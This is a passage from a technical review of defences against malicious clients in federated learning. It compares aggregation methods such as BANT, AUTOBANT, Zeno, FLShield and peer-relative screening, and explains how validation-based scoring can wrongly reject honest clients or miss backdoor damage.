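| ALIE | 4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 85.6 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| Flipped labels | 5 | 20.7 | 88.7 | 86.1 | 88.4 | 85.5 |
| Random gradients | 5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 86.5 |
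| Honest average times −0.5 | 5 | 83.2 | 92.3 | 75.1 | 84.7 | 82.7 |
| Reversed gradients | 6 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 84.6 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Honest average times −0.5 | 7 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 72.5 | 66.6 | 62.3 |

Only the three new methods worked in every test, and their advantage was largest when most clients were Byzantine. But clipping with mixing did better when five clients flipped labels or sent the honest average multiplied by −0.5. BANT also did worse than plain averaging under the second of these attacks. With no attack, BANT had the lowest accuracy of the five methods, about four points below plain averaging.

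AUTOBANT did better than BANT when clients had unequal mixes of classes. With moderate skew, AUTOBANT passed 80% accuracy under attack in about 100 rounds, roughly half as many as BANT needed. With stronger skew, BANT's accuracy fluctuated widely, while AUTOBANT and SIMBANT reached 85% to 88%.

Molodtsov and colleagues ran and tuned all the baselines themselves, and some may have performed worse than they could have. VR Marina, a method that reduces gradient noise, never did better than random guessing, even without an attack. The paper gives Zeno's magnitude penalty as 0.0005 in the text but 0.005 in its list of settings. An independent comparison, with each method tuned separately, would be stronger evidence.

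### Time per round

The table shows the average time per round in seconds when there was no attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Heart recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 17.8 | 41.1 |
| BANT | 29.3 | 46.2 |
| SIMBANT | 33.4 | 55.5 |
| Zeno | 38.1 | 50.3 |
| AUTOBANT | 49.3 | 62.1 |

AUTOBANT takes longest because the server runs a search in every round. Zeno and BANT need the same number of loss evaluations on the same number of examples, so the gap between their times probably comes from the settings or the code. With the ALIE attack on CIFAR-10, a round took 55.9 seconds with BANT, 54.9 with Zeno and 67.3 with AUTOBANT. Plain averaging also slowed to 30.7 seconds, so part of the increase came from simulating the attack.

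### Does the server fit the weights to its own examples?

The more freely the server can choose the weights, the greater the risk of overfitting them to its own examples, which may be why AUTOBANT failed to converge with only 100 images. With ten clients, FedGreed compares at most ten averages per round, while AUTOBANT can adjust nine weights freely (the tenth follows because they must add up to 1). Nine weights are unlikely to overfit 500 images in one round, but AUTOBANT reuses those images in all 200 rounds.

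Without an attack, AUTOBANT showed no sign of serious overfitting. Its CIFAR-10 test accuracy was slightly higher than plain averaging's, which doesn't use the server's images. On the heart recordings, its G-mean was within 0.003 of plain averaging's, even though the 100 examples came from a different source.

The team also varied the number of search steps per round on CIFAR-10, with 500 images and the ALIE attack.

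| Search steps | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 56.5 |
| 30 | 68.6 |
| 45 | 74.4 |
| 60 | 83.3 |
| 75 | 71.5 |

Molodtsov and colleagues attribute the drop at 75 steps to overfitting to one dominant client. A longer search can put nearly all the weight on the update that best suits the server's images, so the model loses the benefit of averaging. They had already smoothed AUTOBANT's weights in the experiments to limit such shifts, although the theorem applies to the method without smoothing.

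This explanation is plausible but uncertain. The team reported 88.2% accuracy under the same attack in the main experiments, which also used 75 steps. The gap between the two results for 75 steps is larger than the drop from 60 steps to 75, so the drop could be due to chance. The paper also doesn't compare the loss on the server's images with the loss on new ones, which would show directly whether the search had overfitted.

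With more clients, the search has more weights to adjust. In a test with 100 clients and the ALIE attack, AUTOBANT's training became noisier and BANT's accuracy dipped periodically. All three methods needed more rounds, but each client also had only a tenth as much data, so the number of weights may not be the main reason. A server operator using AUTOBANT could set aside some clean examples and end each round's search when the loss on them stops falling.

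## When does the score misjudge a client?

Every method that scores updates on clean data relies on the assumption that updates that do badly on that data are bad for the model and that those that do well are safe. Both parts of this assumption can fail even when the validation set is large enough to make sampling error negligible. An honest update may raise the loss because the client's data covers only part of the task, and the loss may fall after a harmful update if the server never tests the inputs it damages.

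### A client that holds only one class

Suppose a model sorts images into classes A and B using one feature, x, which is 0.5 for every A and −0.5 for every B. It computes z = wx + c, where w is the weight on the feature and c is a bias toward A that is the same for every image. It then gives class A a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z). Both w and c start at 0. The validation set has equal numbers of A and B.

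One client holds only images of A. Its training raises w, which is useful, but it also raises c because "A" is always the right answer on its data. Another client holds only images of B and learns the opposite preference.

| Model tested | w | c | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| With the A-only update | 1 | 2 | 0.079 | 1.701 | 0.890 |
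| With the B-only update | 1 | −2 | 1.701 | 0.079 | 0.890 |
| With the average of both | 1 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

Each of the two updates raises the loss when the server tries it alone, so a threshold at zero rejects both. Averaging them lowers the loss by almost a third, because the two preferences cancel and the useful part remains.

If each client had moved only a quarter as far, either update alone would have lowered the loss to 0.663. Clients that send a single gradient are therefore less likely to be falsely rejected in this way than clients that train for many steps.

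Ranking the updates doesn't solve the problem. Suppose five clients hold only A, five hold only B, and a Zeno server scores all ten updates on four images and discards the five with the lowest scores. In 62.5% of rounds, the batch contains more of one class than the other, and the server keeps only the updates from clients that hold the more common class. The favoured class changes from round to round if the server draws fresh batches, but with a fixed validation set that is 51% A, the server would favour the A-only clients every time.

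Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA*, call this selection bias and note that it can occur without an attacker. If clients differ only in their class mix, each honest gradient is, apart from noise, a weighted average of one gradient per class. Every client's gradient may be far from the overall average, so any rule that keeps only a subset of clients can bias the model towards some classes. Their method uses a few examples held by the server to estimate each client's class mix, and rejects a client only if the estimate is impossible, such as a strongly negative share of one class.

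Real clients usually hold more than one class. Experimenters often simulate the differences between clients by drawing each client's class mix from a Dirichlet distribution, where a lower concentration α gives more uneven mixes. *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains that when α is far below 1, a client may have only some of the classes, and honest clients' gradients point in different directions. *OmniMed-FL* (2026), a study of federated medical models, warns that robust rules may then discard genuine information about minority classes, though it did not test this with an attacker.

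A client can also get a low score because the model already classifies its data well. In one run of VARS-FL, the method that uses scores to choose honest clients, recall (the share of a class that the model identifies) rose by between 0.06 and 0.52 for six of 15 traffic classes but fell from 0.90 to 0.79 for one type of attack. Lakas and Ferrag attribute the drop to clients of this kind, whose updates lowered the loss only slightly and who therefore built up poor reputations.

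### Zeno with clients that hold different data

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with clients that drew their images from disjoint datasets. They halved the learning rate to 0.05 but still scored updates on four images. When clients flipped labels, Zeno made reasonable progress while the baselines, especially Krum, did much worse. Zeno's lead was largest when 12 of the 20 clients were faulty.

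Xie and colleagues note that faulty gradients were harder to distinguish from honest ones when clients held disjoint data. They don't report how much the class mix differed between clients or how many honest updates Zeno discarded. The experiment therefore shows that Zeno can work with disjoint data, but not how much clients' data can differ before it stops working.

Their Corollary 2 covers this case. After T rounds, it limits the average squared length of the true gradient to a part that shrinks as 1/√T, plus

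4V/m + 4bG/m + 2b²(m − q)G/(m²(m − b))

As before, V bounds the variance of an honest gradient and G bounds its expected squared length. The new O(b/m) term, 4bG/m, comes from the updates that the server leaves out. Discarding an honest update only makes the average noisier when all clients have similar data, but when their data differ, that update may contain information that no other client has. The server loses up to b of the m updates in the average, and neither more rounds nor larger client batches can recover them.

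Some of this loss would remain even if the server identified every Byzantine client. The corollary defines the true loss as the average over all m clients, including the Byzantine ones, and the server never receives honest gradients for their data.

With 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, and b = 4, the part of the bound that doesn't shrink is 0.125V for similar clients and 0.2V + 0.88G for different ones. These limits are not established, because the proof reuses the mistaken step from Theorem 1, but the reason for the extra G term doesn't depend on that step.

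Corollary 2 also assumes that the server's sample represents all the clients. The average of f_r over possible batches must equal the loss over every client's data, and Xie and colleagues meet this condition by letting the server hold the entire dataset. In *FLShield*, Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) argue that data collected by a server may not represent the clients' varied data. In the two-class example, a server with only images of A would give the A-only update a loss of 0.079 and the B-only update a loss of 1.701. The server would discard every B-only client and could not detect the mistake from its own validation loss.

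### Scoring clients relative to one another

Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, try to reduce false rejections by comparing clients with others in the same round. An honest update can lower accuracy and still be accepted if it isn't far worse than the rest. To compute the score described earlier, the server takes the update's change in accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, subtracts the round's median change, and divides the result by a measure of how much the clients differ.

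That measure is 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance between the changes and their median. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the changes are normally distributed. The server rejects an update if its score is below −3.5 or if it fails a second test of its direction and length.

The table illustrates the score with eight honest clients and two harmful ones. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

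| | Similar honest clients | Very different honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from honest updates | −3, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2 | −9, −6, −3, −3, 0, 0, 3, 6 |
| Changes from harmful updates | −12, −10 | −12, −10 |
| Median | −1 | −3 |
| MAD | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Scores of harmful updates | −4.9, −4.0 | −1.3, −1.0 |
| Largest fall in accuracy that passes | 8.8 | 26.4 |

A threshold at zero would reject four of the eight honest updates in either column, while the relative score accepts them all. But when clients differ from one another, the relative score also accepts harmful updates that it would reject among similar clients, because the spread of honest results widens the acceptable range.

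The score can also understate the harm of an update when most clients have the same effect on accuracy. The MAD is then zero, so the server divides by the ordinary standard deviation, or by the minimum of 0.001 if that is larger. A single very harmful update raises the standard deviation so much that its own score can't fall below about −3.4. For example, if nine updates leave accuracy unchanged and one causes six more errors, that update scores −3.3, rather than the −6 that a divisor of 0.001 would give. Only the second test could then reject it. This case should be rare when clients' data differs, because their effects on accuracy will differ too.

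For the second test, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the round's updates as a reference and computes

(1 + cosine)/2 × exp(−max(0, r − 1.5))

The cosine compares the update's direction with the reference, and r is the update's length divided by the median length. The result must be at least 0.55. An update of ordinary length therefore passes if its cosine is at least 0.1, meaning it is within about 84° of the reference. An update that points exactly the same way as the reference passes if it is no longer than about 2.1 times the median length.

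This test uses no clean data, so it favours whichever clients are in the majority. With six A-only and four B-only clients in the two-class example, the median update is w = 1, c = 2. The B-only updates have a cosine of −0.6 with this median and score 0.2. The server therefore rejects all four, and the resulting model labels every image A.

The server combines the accepted updates using a trimmed mean weighted by trust. A client's trust depends on its current accuracy score, its past scores, the result of the second test and how often it has taken part. The server trims a tenth of the values at each end, rounded down. With ten clients per round, it trims nothing if it rejects even one update, so protection against bad updates then depends mostly on the screening and the weights.

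### What the MNIST test found

Shrestha and Joshi tested the method on MNIST with 50 clients, ten of which took part in each of 100 rounds. A fifth of the clients were attackers that relabelled each digit as the next one throughout training. Shrestha and Joshi used α = 0.5 for moderate differences between clients and α = 0.1 for severe ones. They ran each condition with five random seeds and gave all methods the same data split, attackers and schedule of participants.

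| Result (%) | Moderate differences | Severe differences |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates rejected | 95.82 | 88.55 |
| Honest updates kept | 90.30 | 76.90 |
| Accuracy with screening | 98.37 | 95.25 |
| Accuracy with weights from current scores, no rejection | 98.39 | 96.54 |
| Accuracy with trust weights, no rejection | 98.41 | 96.43 |
| Accuracy with an unweighted trimmed mean | 77.47 | 89.40 |
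| Accuracy with the plain mean | 72.82 | 79.63 |

Screening worked far better than the plain or trimmed mean, whose results varied widely between seeds. But weighting alone did just as well with moderate differences and slightly better with severe ones, even though it let every malicious update into the average. Its advantage in the severe case, about 1.2 to 1.3 points, is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds and may be due to chance. Still, these results don't show that rejecting updates makes the model more accurate than giving them less weight.

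Shrestha and Joshi also value rejection because a project may want to give credit or rewards only for accepted updates. Their figures give reason for caution. An average round has eight honest clients and two malicious ones, so with severe differences the server rejects about 1.85 honest updates and 1.77 malicious ones. More than half of the rejected updates therefore come from honest clients.

The score can misjudge honest clients even without an attack. In one such run, with moderate differences between clients, the server rejected about 10% of honest updates. This lowered accuracy only slightly on an easy task such as MNIST, where final accuracy was 98.45%, compared with 98.58% for the plain mean.

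The overall rates don't show which honest clients the server rejected. Shrestha and Joshi acknowledge that they don't know this, or whether the server mostly rejected clients with unusual class mixes or little data. They also did not measure how many updates each test rejected or how sensitive the results are to the cut-offs of −3.5 and 0.55. Stricter or looser cut-offs might have given a better balance.

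The relative score also depends on the median coming from honest clients. With ten attackers among 50 clients, a random group of ten contains at least five attackers in about 1.8% of rounds. Such rounds would be much more common with a larger share of attackers. The experiments did not test a larger share or clients that adapt to the screening.

### Harm that average loss does not reveal

Two models with the same outputs on a validation batch have the same loss on it, even if one of them fails on every other input. If the validation set lacks some kind of input, no test on that set can detect damage that affects only that kind, and adding more examples of the kinds already present doesn't help. Backdoors, for example, make a model misclassify only inputs with a chosen trigger. *FedSurrogate* (2026) notes that they preserve accuracy on clean data and so escape basic validation.

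Damage can also stay hidden when the affected inputs are in the validation set but rare. Suppose an update lowers the loss by 0.01 on 99% of the examples and raises it by 0.5 on the other 1%. The average loss still falls by about 0.005, so the update looks helpful.

Experiments by Kabir and colleagues show how much average and local harm can differ. In these experiments, 40% of clients were malicious and tried to make the model misclassify one class. The table compares a server that removes every malicious update with one that has no defence.

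| Dataset | Overall accuracy, all removed (%) | Overall accuracy, no defence (%) | Recall on target class, all removed (%) | Recall on target class, no defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.8 | 82.9 | 82.0 | 36.9 |
| E-MNIST | 99.4 | 96.0 | 99.3 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 76.2 | 83.6 | 50.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the model stopped correctly classifying a third of the images in the target class, while overall accuracy fell by less than three points. The harm was easier to see on a fourth dataset, of loan records, where overall accuracy fell by more than 18 points.

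A server can look for this kind of damage by scoring each class separately. In FLShield, the server merges similar updates into combined models, and a group of clients measures how each combined model changes the loss on every class. After discarding outlying reports, the server ranks the combined models by their result on the worst-affected class and keeps the top half. On CIFAR-10, FLShield's two versions kept recall on the target class at 81.1% and 83.6%.

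Clients can also test the model on inputs that the server may not have. In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) had clients check the updated global model, including its performance on each class. Kabir and colleagues object that if attackers taint the global model in every round, a server that can only accept or reject the whole model may never make progress.

Per-class scoring is more likely to falsely reject clients with few classes. In the two-class example, the A-only update raises the average loss by 0.197 but the loss on B by 1.008, so it scores much worse under a worst-class rule. Merging similar updates wouldn't help, because it would combine A-only clients with each other. FLShield did nearly as well as perfect removal in tests with non-IID data, but in one of the two set-ups, half of each client's images still came from outside its main class. Per-class scoring also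 misses damage to a small group of inputs within a class if results on the rest of the class mask it.

### Room for honest clients is room for attackers

Any cut-off that accepts an honest update with a poor score also accepts a harmful update with the same score. Zeno's ranking lemma guarantees only that each kept update scores at least as well as the honest update of the same rank. A Byzantine update can therefore score as badly as the worst honest update in that comparison and still enter the average.

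When clients have similar data, an update that passes can do little damage, because even the worst honest update is usually nearly as good as the best. The possible damage grows as clients become more different. In the illustration of peer-relative scores, an update could lower the model's accuracy by 8.8 points and still pass when honest clients were similar, but by 26.4 points when they were not. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes the same problem for rules that compare updates with one another: Byzantine gradients are harder to distinguish when honest ones differ more.

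Updates with equal scores can do different amounts of harm once the server averages them. The A-only and B-only updates each raise the loss, but their errors cancel in the average. Byzantine errors may all point the same way instead of cancelling. When clients differ, this weakens Xie and colleagues' argument that a Byzantine update is harmless if it scores as well as an honest one.

Even a Byzantine client that behaves like an honest one can do some harm. Suppose four A-only and four B-only clients are honest, and two Byzantine clients send the same update as the A-only ones. The average now has w = 1 and c = 0.4, and the loss on B rises from 0.474 to 0.644. Bao and He show that such clients can shift the average class mix by an amount proportional to their share of all clients. They conclude that an error of this order is unavoidable for a rule that would keep all the updates if every client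 were honest, because honest clients could have sent the same updates.

A server with validation data could also give the A-only updates less weight until the combined model does equally well on both classes. AUTOBANT's search for weights could do this. But the server would need to know that the right mix is half A and half B. If its validation set had the wrong mix, the same search would move the model away from what the honest clients' data supports.
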